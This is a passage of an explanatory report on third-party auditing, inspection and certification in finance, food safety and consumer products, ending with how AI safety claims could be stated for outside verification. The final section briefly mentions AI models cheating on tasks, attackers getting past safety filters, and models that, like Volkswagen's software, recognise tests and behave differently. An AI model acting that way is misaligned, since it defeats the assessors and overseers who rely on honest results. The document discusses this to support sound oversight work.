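The German payments company Wirecard claimed to hold large sums in accounts that a trustee managed in Asia. EY, another of the big audit firms, gave it clean opinions for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held the money, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard.

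After press reports of fraud, Wirecard hired KPMG for a special examination, and in April 2020 KPMG said it could not verify cash Wirecard claimed to hold. By then the money was supposedly in two banks in the Philippines. In June, both banks said the documents showing the bank accounts were false, and its auditor, EY, refused to sign Wirecard's 2019 financial statements. Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. It filed for insolvency a week after EY's refusal.

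In 2023, Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. Given EY's size, the ban was probably a heavier penalty for the firm than the fine.

EY could have caught this fraud with one of the oldest procedures in auditing, a direct inquiry to the bank, without a better formula or a larger sample. The inquiry exposed the fraud quickly once somebody insisted on a genuine answer.

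### The board that inspects the auditors

Until 2002, large American audit firms reviewed one another. Weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that it had passed such a review by Deloitte. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act replaced this arrangement with the PCAOB, a nonprofit supervised by the SEC. According to the SEC (2026), the PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and disciplines offenders. It is funded mainly by a fee on listed companies and brokers, so it does not depend on the audit firms' goodwill. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI.

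A firm must register before it can audit a listed company. The PCAOB inspects the six largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. At KPMG in 2025, inspectors looked at parts of 64 audits. They chose 48 because the risk of error seemed high and 12 at random, while a special team picked the remaining four to study particular topics. The firm gets a draft of the findings and can contest them before the PCAOB publishes them.

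The PCAOB's inspection reports identify the audited companies only by letters, such as "Issuer A". The PCAOB also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality-control system secret for 12 months, and publishes them only if the firm fails to fix the problems in that time. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, but investors may rely on a firm with weak quality control for a year without knowing it.

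The board can fine firms and individuals or bar them from auditing listed companies. In 2024 it fined KPMG's Dutch firm a record $25 million over cheating in staff training exams. Its cases are slow to become public because the law keeps them confidential until a settlement or final decision. The SEC's chief accountant has complained that firms "slow roll" their cases for this reason, according to the National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026).

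The best-known result of an inspection is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion when it signed. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures, the latest of which the PCAOB published in August 2026:

| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 | 2025 |
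|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Big Four combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Error rates are much higher outside the Big Four. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that the PCAOB found problems in 39% of audits across all the firms it inspected in 2024.

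A deficiency shows that the auditor promised more confidence than its work supported, but the accounts may still be correct. The PCAOB found eight deficient audits at KPMG in 2025 and did not classify any of the opinions as incorrect. It often cannot tell whether an opinion is incorrect, because its inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but have no direct access to the company's books.

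The deficiency rate also doesn't apply to a firm's audits in general, because inspectors mostly pick the risky ones. At KPMG, all eight deficient audits had been picked for risk, and none of the 12 picked at random had a deficiency of this kind. But 12 clean results suggest only that the rate across the firm's audits is below about 22%, counting just the parts of each audit that inspectors read.

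The Big Four's combined deficiency rate fell to 8% in a year. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) questions whether the firms really improved so much. It estimates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%, and puts the odds of a drop to 8% by chance at 1 in 14,000. The four inspection reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. The article suggests that some firms persuaded the PCAOB to remove findings, but acknowledges that this is speculation.

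The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspections became more lenient, or inspectors chose different kinds of audits. The split between KPMG audits picked for risk and those picked at random did not change from 2024 to 2025, but the inspectors' view of which audits are risky may have changed. A company's audit committee is better placed than the public to find out, because it can ask its auditor which findings in the draft inspection report were left out of the final one, and PCAOB rules allow the firm to answer.

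### The board's standing in 2026

It is easy to be suspicious because the board itself is under pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the provision was removed in the Senate. In January 2026 the SEC appointed a new board chairman, who had spent 40 years at EY, and three other new members. One member of the old board remained.

The SEC also approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million for the PCAOB, 9.4% less than the year before. The board expected to end the year with 817 staff, down from 864, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. It has adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC has set up its own group to pursue misconduct by auditors.

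The board has also loosened some rules. In September it amended a 2024 standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, after firms complained about the cost. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the board dropped a requirement for an external quality control function, which would have given the largest firms an independent view of their systems. The rest of the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026. The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) would focus inspections on these quality-control systems, with reviews of individual audits as a supplement. This could catch the causes of bad audits earlier. But the law initially keeps findings about quality control confidential, so the public may learn less unless the reports also change.

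The PCAOB is still useful because it has legal powers, hundreds of staff and a published record for each large firm. But its independence from the auditors does not protect it from the government, which appoints its members and approves its budget.

### What people think an audit promises

An auditor who gives a clean opinion promises only reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement. Many people take the opinion to mean that the company is sound and its managers are honest. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap.

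A company can fail soon after its accounts receive a clean audit opinion. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean opinion on February 24, 2023, and regulators closed the bank two weeks later. Accounting rules had allowed the bank to list one large group of its bonds on the balance sheet at about $15 billion more than they were worth. The notes to the accounts disclosed the difference, so a reader could learn from them that the bank was in danger. Critics have asked whether KPMG should also have warned that the bank might not survive.

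Auditing standards require reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material misstatement "whether due to error or fraud", although auditors sometimes say that finding fraud is not their job. Their record of finding it is poor. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that auditors had brought about 10% of them to light, while employees had revealed 17%. The study leaves out frauds that auditors stopped before they became public, so it understates what audits achieve by an unknown amount.

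The accounting researcher Brenda Porter identified three causes of the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors do. Some people expect things that no audit could deliver at a sensible price, such as a check of every transaction. Other expectations are reasonable but go beyond the standards, and meeting them requires changing the standards. The third cause is that some auditors do less than the standards require. Clearer wording in the auditor's report helps only with the unreasonable expectations. Wirecard's investors expected EY, its auditor, to have asked the bank about the company's money, which an ordinary audit should have included.

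## How food plants are inspected and audited

A food plant usually chooses and pays its private auditor, as a listed company does. Government inspectors also visit the plant, and sometimes its customers send their own staff. All three rely heavily on a safety plan that the plant wrote itself.

### The plant's own hazard plan

Most such plans follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). The food company Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s while making food for astronauts. Food Safety Magazine lists HACCP's seven principles, which are easiest to follow in an example.

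A peanut butter plant first works out what could make its product dangerous, such as salmonella on the raw nuts. It then finds the critical control point, the step where it can remove the danger, which is roasting. It sets a critical limit for that step, a minimum temperature and roasting time. Workers monitor the temperature, and if it drops too low, they take a corrective action that the plant chose in advance, such as destroying the batch. Someone verifies that the system works, for example by testing the roaster's thermometer against a more accurate one. The plant keeps records of all this.

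A food safety plan covers only the hazards that the people who wrote it thought of. If rain leaks through the roof and carries salmonella onto nuts that have already been roasted, even a perfect temperature log will not show the contamination.

### Why testing the product is not enough

Suppose one jar in 1,000 contains salmonella, and the plant tests 60 jars from the batch with a test that always detects it. The chance that all 60 are clean is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%, so the plant finds the salmonella only about 6% of the time. By the rule of three, it would need to test about 3,000 jars for a 95% chance of finding it, and it can't sell a jar after testing it.

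If one jar in 20 is contaminated, testing 60 jars will detect the contamination 95% of the time. A positive result is strong evidence of a problem, but a negative result does little to rule out rare contamination, so retesting is dangerous. If a plant gets a positive result from a batch with one contaminated jar in 1,000 and tests another 60 jars, the second set will come out clean 94% of the time.

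Checking the process covers more of the product than testing sample jars does. An inspector can use a reliable record of the roaster's temperature to learn something about every jar, including those nobody opened.

### Who inspects, who chooses them and who pays

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees most American food plants, while the Department of Agriculture covers meat and poultry. Federal law requires the FDA to inspect high-risk domestic plants at least every three years and others at least every five. State officials do many of these inspections under contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2025 that the FDA had missed its inspection targets since 2018.

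Retailers and large food makers want more frequent checks, so they require suppliers to pass a private audit, usually every year. Private auditors are often the only outsiders who inspect a plant, according to ABC7. The buyer typically says which standards it accepts, and the supplier then hires an audit firm.

The plant learns the date of an announced audit well in advance. The auditor meets the managers, walks along the production line, looks at storage areas and hand-washing stations, and talks to workers. The auditor then reads the hazard plan, temperature logs, cleaning schedules, pest-control reports and test results, and tells the managers what was wrong at a closing meeting. The plant later receives a report, often with a score, which it passes on to customers. Advance notice helps the plant have the right people and papers ready, but it also gives managers time to clean up or remove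 an awkward test result from the file.

For imported food, the FDA's *Accredited Third-Party Certification Program* describes a longer chain, in which the agency recognizes accreditation bodies, which accredit certification bodies, which audit and certify foreign plants. Participation is voluntary, but the FDA's *Accreditation of Third-Party Certification Bodies to Conduct Food Safety Audits* (2015) makes certification a condition of a program that gives importers faster entry for their goods. The FDA can also require certificates for particular risky foods.

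Under the federal regulations published online in the eCFR, a foreign plant may first order a practice audit for its own use, but only a separate regulatory audit can lead to a certificate. The certifier must arrive unannounced and must tell the FDA immediately about any serious risk to public health. An ordinary private auditor in the United States has no such general duty. The plant still pays the certifier, so the conflict of interest remains despite the added supervision.

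| Check | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | Does the plant know the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant's own HACCP checks | The plant | The plant | Yes |
| Government inspection | The government | Mostly taxpayers | Usually not, for domestic plants |
| Private audit for a retailer | Usually the plant, within the retailer's rules | Usually the plant | Usually |
| A buyer's own audit | The buyer | The buyer | It varies |
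| Certification under the FDA's import program | The plant, from accredited certifiers | The plant | Not the exact day |

### Peanut Corporation of America

Peanut Corporation of America (PCA) supplied peanut butter and paste to many other food companies. On March 27, 2008, an auditor from the American Institute of Baking rated its plant in Blakely, Georgia, "superior", according to The New York Times' *Food Safety Problems Slip Past Private Inspectors*. He was auditing the plant for Kellogg and other buyers, but PCA paid him. PCA knew he was coming, he had less than a day to check the whole plant, and nobody required him to test for salmonella.

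PCA's own tests had been finding salmonella since June 2007. Caroline Smith DeWaal, a food safety advocate, told the Senate that on 12 occasions, when products tested positive, PCA retested them to get a negative result and then shipped them. According to Supermarket News, Kellogg's chief executive said none of the salmonella or hygiene problems appeared in the audit reports his company received for 2007 and 2008. The outbreak made at least 691 people ill and was linked to nine deaths. In 2015, a judge sentenced PCA's former president to 28 years in prison.

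Nestlé had already refused to buy from PCA after sending its own auditors. CIDRAP's *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009) reports that at the Georgia plant in 2002 they saw rodent droppings, insects and places where raw nuts could contaminate finished products, and found no plan for dealing with salmonella. They found similar problems at PCA's Texas plant in 2006. Nestlé's auditors worked for a company that would suffer if the peanuts were bad, whereas PCA could replace AIB with another auditing firm. The comparison is imperfect because AIB gave its "superior" rating six years after Nestlé's visit to Georgia.

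Some buyers also had an earlier private audit that, according to Representative Henry Waxman, showed the Georgia plant had no critical control points, meaning it had no plan to kill salmonella. A buyer who looked only at the overall rating could easily have missed this. Not every company can audit its suppliers as Nestlé did. The co-owner of a small grocery chain told the same hearing that small businesses lack the money to do so, and Kellogg's chief executive asked for FDA inspections that every buyer could rely on.

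The timing of events weakens one well-known accusation against AIB. Representative Bart Stupak quoted a December 2008 email in which AIB's auditor called PCA's plant manager a "lucky guy" and told him about a coming audit. In his statement on SooToday, Stupak said this audit led to a "superior" rating. But the Georgia plant had received its rating nine months before the email. According to Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009), AIB's chief executive said the email was about an audit planned for March 2009, and that another audit firm had also praised PCA in 2008. If he was right about the other firm, replacing AIB would not have been enough.

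### Jensen Farms

In July 2011, an auditor gave Jensen Farms, a cantaloupe grower in Colorado, a score of 96%. Within weeks, people who had eaten its melons fell ill with listeria. The final count in the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *2011 Outbreak of Listeria Infections Linked to Whole Cantaloupes from Jensen Farms* (2012) was 33 deaths.

Just Food's *Jensen Farms ignored FDA guidelines* says the farm had hired the audit firm Primus Labs, which subcontracted the work to Bio Food Safety. CIDRAP's *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012) summarizes a House committee investigation, which found that the auditor had noted that the wash water contained nothing to kill germs. A year earlier, when the farm was still using chlorine, the same firm had given it 95%, so its score rose by one point after it dropped an important safeguard.

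The audit criteria explain this. Bio Food Safety deducted points for breaking FDA regulations but not for ignoring FDA guidance, and the FDA had only draft guidance for cantaloupe processing. Bio Food Safety's president told the committee, "Guidelines are opinions . . . regulations are law". The head of Primus said his firm measured clients against ordinary industry standards and did not push them toward best practice. An auditor can apply criteria like these correctly and still give a dangerous plant an excellent score.

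In 2010, Bio Food Safety's president had also suggested that the farm replace a cooling machine because its recirculating water could spread germs. Partly on this advice, the farm bought second-hand equipment that had been used on potatoes and was hard to clean. The FDA later named the equipment and the untreated water as two probable causes of the contamination. The advice had a sensible purpose, but the firm was then auditing a change it had helped to bring about, as Andersen had at Enron.

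The FDA found listeria in 13 of the 39 samples it took in September. Swabs of the equipment might have caught the problem in July, but the private audit did not include them. After the outbreak, Primus and the FDA said that retailers would start requiring auditors to take such samples.

### Melamine and the loss of trust in Chinese milk

In 2008, suppliers in China were adding water to milk and hiding the dilution with melamine, an industrial chemical. The usual protein test measures nitrogen, and melamine contains a lot of it, so the diluted milk passed. The chemical damaged children's kidneys. China's health ministry counted about 294,000 sick children and six deaths. Sanlu, the company at the center of the scandal, had been exempt from routine government inspections because of its supposedly good record.

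Officials then tested infant formula from 109 companies and found melamine in products from 22 of them. Many parents stopped trusting the other 87 as well and bought foreign formula for years. In 2013 Hong Kong limited travelers to about two cans each because mainland visitors were emptying its shops of formula.

The parents' reaction was reasonable, since they couldn't test the milk themselves and the checks they relied on had missed a fifth of the producers. But it also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. Careful producers, like careful AI developers, therefore have a commercial reason to want strict checks on their competitors.

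### How an inspector's schedule affects the result

PCA and Jensen Farms could choose their auditors. Public inspectors do not have that conflict of interest, but their results can still depend on factors unrelated to the place they are inspecting.

*Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) studied 12,017 inspections by 86 public inspectors in Alaska and in counties in Illinois and New Jersey. The inspectors visited 3,399 restaurants, grocery stores, schools and similar places, and cited an average of 2.4 violations per visit. The study compared the same inspector's visits to the same place, so that differences in strictness between inspectors or in cleanliness between places would not distort the result.

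Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations with each further inspection in a day, so a restaurant visited fourth would receive about 9% fewer citations than if it had been visited first. They also cited about 5% fewer when a visit might keep them at work late. They were stricter after finding many violations, citing about 1.5% more at the next place for each extra violation at the previous one.

Ibanez and Toffel checked the places' earlier records and found almost no sign that inspectors visited the worst ones first, which would have produced the same pattern without any fatigue. However, they could not observe the true number of violations, and private auditors who spend a full day at one plant may behave differently.

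The later version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, estimates that inspectors would find 11% more violations if the effects of the daily schedule disappeared and the extra strictness after a bad visit doubled. Ibanez and Toffel calculate in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that these changes could prevent 44% of American hospitalizations for foodborne illness. That is hard to believe, partly because people also get ill from food they prepare at home. The figure is based on an older study of restaurant grades in Los Angeles, and Ibanez and Toffel present it as an illustration. If the newly found violations were half as dangerous as the others, the figure would fall to 22%.

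Food Safety News' *Harvard researchers say fixing food safety inspectors’ schedules could end many violations* (2018) mentions inexpensive remedies suggested by the researchers, including limiting inspectors to one or two visits a day and sending them to the riskiest places first.

### Unannounced audits and other reforms

The Food Safety Modernization Act became law in January 2011, after the peanut outbreak but before the one at Jensen Farms. It requires most food plants to have a written hazard plan and lets the FDA order recalls. FDA inspectors can now examine the test results a plant keeps under its plan, which makes it riskier to hide positive results as PCA did. The FDA has also turned some of its advice on wash water and equipment for fresh produce into binding rules, so auditors can no longer treat all of that advice as opinion.

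The main private standards now require at least one unannounced audit every three years. This makes it harder for plants to prepare specially for the auditor, but the other audits can still be announced. There is little direct evidence on how much safer surprise visits make food. In health care, *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) estimates that making inspections unpredictable could increase effort by the same amount as holding 12% more inspections. In May 2025, the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants, many of which had previously received notice.

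Surprise visits do little good if nobody acts on what inspectors find. Government inspectors recorded 69 violations in a year at a Boar's Head meat plant in Virginia, but the plant kept operating until a 2024 listeria outbreak that killed 10 people.

The 2011 law set up FDA supervision for certifiers of foreign plants but not for the private auditors who inspect most American ones. In 2012, members of the House committee that had investigated Jensen Farms asked the FDA to write rules for third-party audits, according to *Congressional Representatives Press FDA For Action on Third-Party Audits* (Carvajal, 2012). Domestic auditors still do not need the FDA's approval. CongressDocket lists a Third-Party Certification and Inspection Modernization Act among the bills sent to a House committee in 2026.

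## How consumer products are tested, marked and recalled

Electrical appliance makers usually choose and pay the laboratory that checks their products, just as most food plants choose and pay their auditors. But the laboratory owns the safety mark on the product, inspects the factory without warning and can withdraw the mark.

### How a heater gets its mark

A company that wants to sell a portable electric heater in the United States with the UL mark applies to UL Solutions, which now runs the testing business of Underwriters Laboratories. The two companies first settle which standard applies. For portable heaters, it is UL 1278. Manufacturers, regulators and other interested groups sit on the committee that writes such standards, but no single company controls the text.

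The company sends samples, and UL's engineers try to make them fail. They drape cloth over a running heater, tip it over, pull on the cord and measure how much current leaks to parts a user could touch. If the heater fails, the company can change the design and try again.

The company could send a heater built with unusual care, so UL writes a detailed description of the approved design and its parts and compares it with what the factory produces. According to UL Solutions' *FUStart* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, an inspector often has to check the first production run before any marked products leave a new factory. After that, inspectors normally arrive unannounced, usually at least four times a year for appliances. They pick heaters at random, compare them with the description, and check that the factory runs its own required tests with accurate instruments. Under UL Solutions' *Service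 Terms* (2023), they can also take samples from shops, where the factory cannot prepare them.

If an inspector finds that the heaters contain a cheaper heat switch than the approved one, the inspector writes a notice, and the manufacturer must correct the heaters, remove the mark from them or scrap them. If the manufacturer breaks the contract, UL can end it immediately and take back unused labels, which UL owns though the manufacturer pays for them. The manufacturer must also tell UL about design changes and any report that the heater could be seriously dangerous.

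The UL mark means that samples of a product passed testing and that UL checks from time to time whether the factory still makes the same product. That is probably less than many shoppers assume. UL's contract bars advertising that implies UL guarantees a product's safety, and the manufacturer remains responsible for every product it sells.

Some marks are also fake. In December 2025, UL Solutions (2025) warned about carbon monoxide detectors on Amazon that carried its mark without permission. UL had never evaluated them and did not know whether they met any safety requirements. In July 2026 it found unauthorized marks on pipe fittings for fire sprinklers. A buyer with a lot at stake can look up the model in UL's online directory.

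Getting dangerous heaters out of people's homes takes a recall, not just withdrawal of the mark. American companies must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about a product defect that could create a substantial hazard, generally within 24 hours of learning of it. The CPSC can seek an order for a recall but usually negotiates a voluntary one, and the law limits what it may say about a named product in the meantime. Recalls work much better for stock in warehouses than for products already sold. CPSC staff reported in 2017 that only about 6% of recalled products in consumers' hands had been returned, repaired or otherwise dealt with.

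### Why makers pay for a mark the law may not require

No general federal law requires a home heater to carry the UL mark, but many large retailers refuse to stock appliances without a recognized mark. Insurers backed UL's founder in the 1890s because electrical fires were costing them money, and they still have an interest in certified products. Local electrical codes matter more for equipment wired into a building, because inspectors often look for a mark before approving the installation.

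These pressures reach many products, and Brundage and colleagues report that the UL mark goes on 22 billion a year. But they conclude that legal requirements have often been necessary to get every manufacturer to take part. Careful manufacturers may buy certification to reassure retailers, but a careless one can look for a shop or website that does not require it.

UL's size helps it resist pressure from the companies that pay it. UL Solutions (2026) reported more than $3 billion in revenue for 2025, so losing one heater company as a customer would hurt it less than becoming known for passing heaters that catch fire.

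### Competing laboratories

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety in the United States, requires certification for 39 types of product used at work. According to OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions for NRTLs and NRTL Applicants*, the duty falls on employers, because the agency has no authority over manufacturers. Manufacturers still have a strong reason to get their products certified, since employers are their customers.

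OSHA recognizes private laboratories to test the products rather than testing them itself. The laboratories must be able to test to the relevant standards, inspect factories and handle complaints, and they must be completely independent of the companies that make, sell or use the products. Recognition covers only particular standards and sites, and a laboratory has to renew it every five years. OSHA assesses each laboratory at least once every two years and can revoke its recognition.

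OSHA treats all laboratories recognized for the same standard as capable of certifying to it, and does not rank them. A manufacturer can therefore choose a cheaper competitor to UL, and the mark will count the same. Competition keeps prices down, but it may also reward a laboratory for inspecting factories less often. Eurofins, a testing company, points out on its sales page *Follow-Up Inspections* that OSHA requires only two factory visits a year for most products, and asks why customers should pay for four.

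OSHA requires recognized laboratories to visit each factory at least twice a year, and at least four times if the laboratory suspects a problem or the product is for places with a risk of explosion. With few exceptions, the visits must be unannounced. FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020) calls this requirement one of the most notable changes in OSHA's 2019 directive.

The directive also addresses two problems seen in finance and food. A laboratory may tell a manufacturer that its product failed but must not help redesign it, which prevents the laboratory from judging its own advice in the way Jensen Farms' auditor did. If a laboratory accepts a certification from a competitor, it must get the competitor's full report and its factory inspection reports from the past 12 months, with evidence of how the manufacturer resolved any problems. This makes it harder for a manufacturer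 to escape a strict laboratory by switching. However, the rule may not stop a manufacturer from going to another laboratory if its product failed at the first and was never certified there.

### Children's products and the CE mark

In 2007, companies recalled millions of toys in the United States, many of them because of lead paint. Congress responded the next year with a law that requires third-party testing of most products designed for children aged 12 or under. A laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) accepts must test samples before the product goes on sale, and the manufacturer or importer then issues a certificate based on the results. If production continues, the company usually has to repeat the tests at least once a year and after any change that could affect the results.

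The company still chooses and pays the laboratory. It may even own the laboratory, if the CPSC is satisfied that the staff are protected from pressure and can confidentially report attempts to influence them.

In the European Union, a manufacturer can test a toy itself, declare it compliant and apply the CE mark if it follows official standards that cover all the toy's risks. If the standards don't cover a risk, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor, called a notified body. Governments designate these bodies and notify the European Commission of their choices. Riskier goods, such as many medical devices, always require a notified body.

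The CE mark looks the same on a kettle that only its manufacturer has checked and on a pacemaker, so shoppers can easily misread it. The pacemaker also has a four-digit number beside the mark, which identifies a notified body involved in checking production. OSHA tells American employers that the CE mark is unrelated to US safety requirements and cannot replace the mark of a recognized laboratory.

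Outside testing of every type of toy is expensive, especially for small manufacturers, but self-declaration deters companies from making false claims only if they expect the authorities to check. Comparing injury figures would not show which approach is better, because the two markets have different products and different ways of counting injuries.

### PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants. The EU puts these in its highest risk class for medical devices, so PIP needed a notified body and hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company. TÜV Rheinland approved the design documents and checked PIP's quality system, but PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel.

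TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced its visits in advance. It did not examine PIP's business records or any finished implants. PIP's founder told the police that employees hid the evidence before the inspectors came. The fraud ended in March 2010, when French regulators inspected the factory after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court sentenced the founder to four years in prison in 2013.

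A German patient sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that it could have discovered the fraud from delivery notes and invoices, which would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved gel for the implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland replied that PIP had deceived it and that testing implants was not its job.

In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left compensation to national law, and national courts reached different conclusions. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim later in 2017, though in another PIP case in 2020 it accepted that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients. French appeal courts found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

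Under the 2017 ruling, an assessor could miss a large fraud without necessarily breaking the rules that then applied. The EU has since changed those rules. Notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit to a medical device manufacturer at least once every five years, and must test samples of its devices or check how they were made. These visits can be much further apart than those to a heater factory, which take place at least every six months.

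### Volkswagen

Unlike PIP, which had to hide its silicone from visitors, Volkswagen could let regulators test its actual cars. Software in its diesel models recognized the standard emissions test from steering-wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and then turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

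The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, exposed this through a study that it hoped would show that diesel cars built for the strict American rules stayed clean in ordinary driving. It hired researchers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in a California laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment or driving conditions were unlikely to explain the Volkswagen results.

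The researchers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators retested them and still found high emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had threatened not to approve its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the cheating software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal fine.

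Regulators had used a fixed, published test so that every manufacturer faced the same conditions. This also made the test easy for a car's software to recognize. Assessors of AI models now face the same problem, even when nobody has programmed the model to cheat. The EU added on-road emissions tests in 2017. They are harder to recognize, but traffic, weather and hills make the results less consistent from one car to another.

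### Crash-test ratings

American car companies certify their own models as meeting federal crash rules. Separately, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes ratings. In its frontal test, a car hits a wall at 35 miles per hour. The agency measures the forces on the dummies, estimates the chance of serious injury and converts it into a rating of one to five stars, which the seller must show on a new car's window sticker.

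A buyer can use the star ratings without knowing anything about injuries or car design. But frontal ratings are comparable only between cars of similar weight. The frontal test crashes a car into a wall, which is like hitting an identical car, so it does not show what happens when a small five-star car hits a heavy truck.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, also buys and crashes cars. It estimates that drivers of cars with the top rating in its original frontal test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest. Some of that difference may come from who buys which car, but it is still strong evidence that the test measures something useful. Designing cars to do well on the test probably saves lives.

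Manufacturers can also design too narrowly for a test. In 2012, the IIHS introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury models, only three got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and results improved. In 2016, the IIHS tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough for the top rating on the passenger's side. The IIHS then began rating that side too.

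Ratings also go out of date as tests get harder. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test program, gave the Fiat Punto five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, because the program had added requirements that the old design could not meet. Anyone comparing two five-star cars therefore needs to know the year of each test.

### Recognizing laboratories across borders

A German shop that buys heaters from Vietnam may get test results from a laboratory it doesn't know. The shop can check whether Vietnam's accreditation body has examined the laboratory's staff, equipment and methods against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, but then it has to trust the accreditation body.

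Accreditation bodies deal with this by examining one another. A team from other countries visits the Vietnamese body, reviews its work and watches its assessors examine a laboratory. If the body passes, it can join an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation set up in 2000. Members of the arrangement agree to treat one another's accreditations as equivalent, so a manufacturer can avoid paying for the same test in every country.

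Governments decide how far to rely on this arrangement. The CPSC requires laboratories that test children's products to be accredited by a member of the arrangement. OSHA assesses laboratories itself, but lets them use test results from foreign laboratories in an international scheme for electrical equipment. The American laboratory must still physically inspect a representative sample and check that the foreign tests covered any extra US requirements. It also remains responsible for the factory visits.

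Accreditation bodies that examine one another have a reason to be lenient, as American audit firms did when they reviewed one another before 2002. EU law removes another reason for leniency, competition for customers, by allowing each country only one national accreditation body, which may not operate for profit or compete with the others. A laboratory in the EU generally has to use its own country's body, so it cannot choose a more lenient one.

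## Stating an AI safety claim so that an outsider can check it

A laboratory that tests a heater can look up in UL 1278 what the heater has to withstand. Nobody has written an equivalent standard for a frontier AI model, so an assessor usually has to start from the developer's claims, and often no test could settle them.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verifying a claim, which means finding out whether it is true, from evaluating a system or practice against a standard. For example, an assessor can verify a developer's claim that it tested a model for two days without showing that two days were enough.

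### Five kinds of claim

Most AI safety claims are about what a model cannot do, what a safeguard blocks, how a model behaves, how well a company protects its weights and data, or whether the company followed its own policy. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

| Claim about | Example | Evidence for it | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
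| Capability | The model cannot plan a working attack on a power company's network | Experts with good tools and plenty of time fail to get a plan from a version that does not refuse | One plan that works |
| Safeguards | The filters stop customers from getting help with nerve agents | Skilled attackers fail to get past the filters that customers face | A method that gets past them repeatedly |
| Behavior | The model cheats on fewer than 1% of tasks | A low rate in realistic tests and in records of real use | A rate above 1% |
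| Security | A criminal gang could not copy the weights | Access records, and hired hackers who fail to reach the weights | Hired hackers who succeed, or a copy that nobody had recorded |
| Policy | The company ran every test its policy requires before release | Dated test results and minutes of the release decision | A required test that is missing or came after the release |

An assessor needs different versions of the model to check different claims. Capability tests need a version that doesn't refuse questions, because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it. To check a claim about safeguards, the assessor needs the version that customers use.

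A claim that a model lacks a capability is easy to refute but hard to support, because a failed attempt to elicit the capability may only mean that the assessor did not try hard enough. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes letting outside teams use their own methods and make their own claim about a capability. For GPT-5, the topics included hacking, deception and planning laboratory work. Letting outside teams make the claim stops the developer from choosing an easy one, but it may mean that nobody has said in advance which result would be bad.

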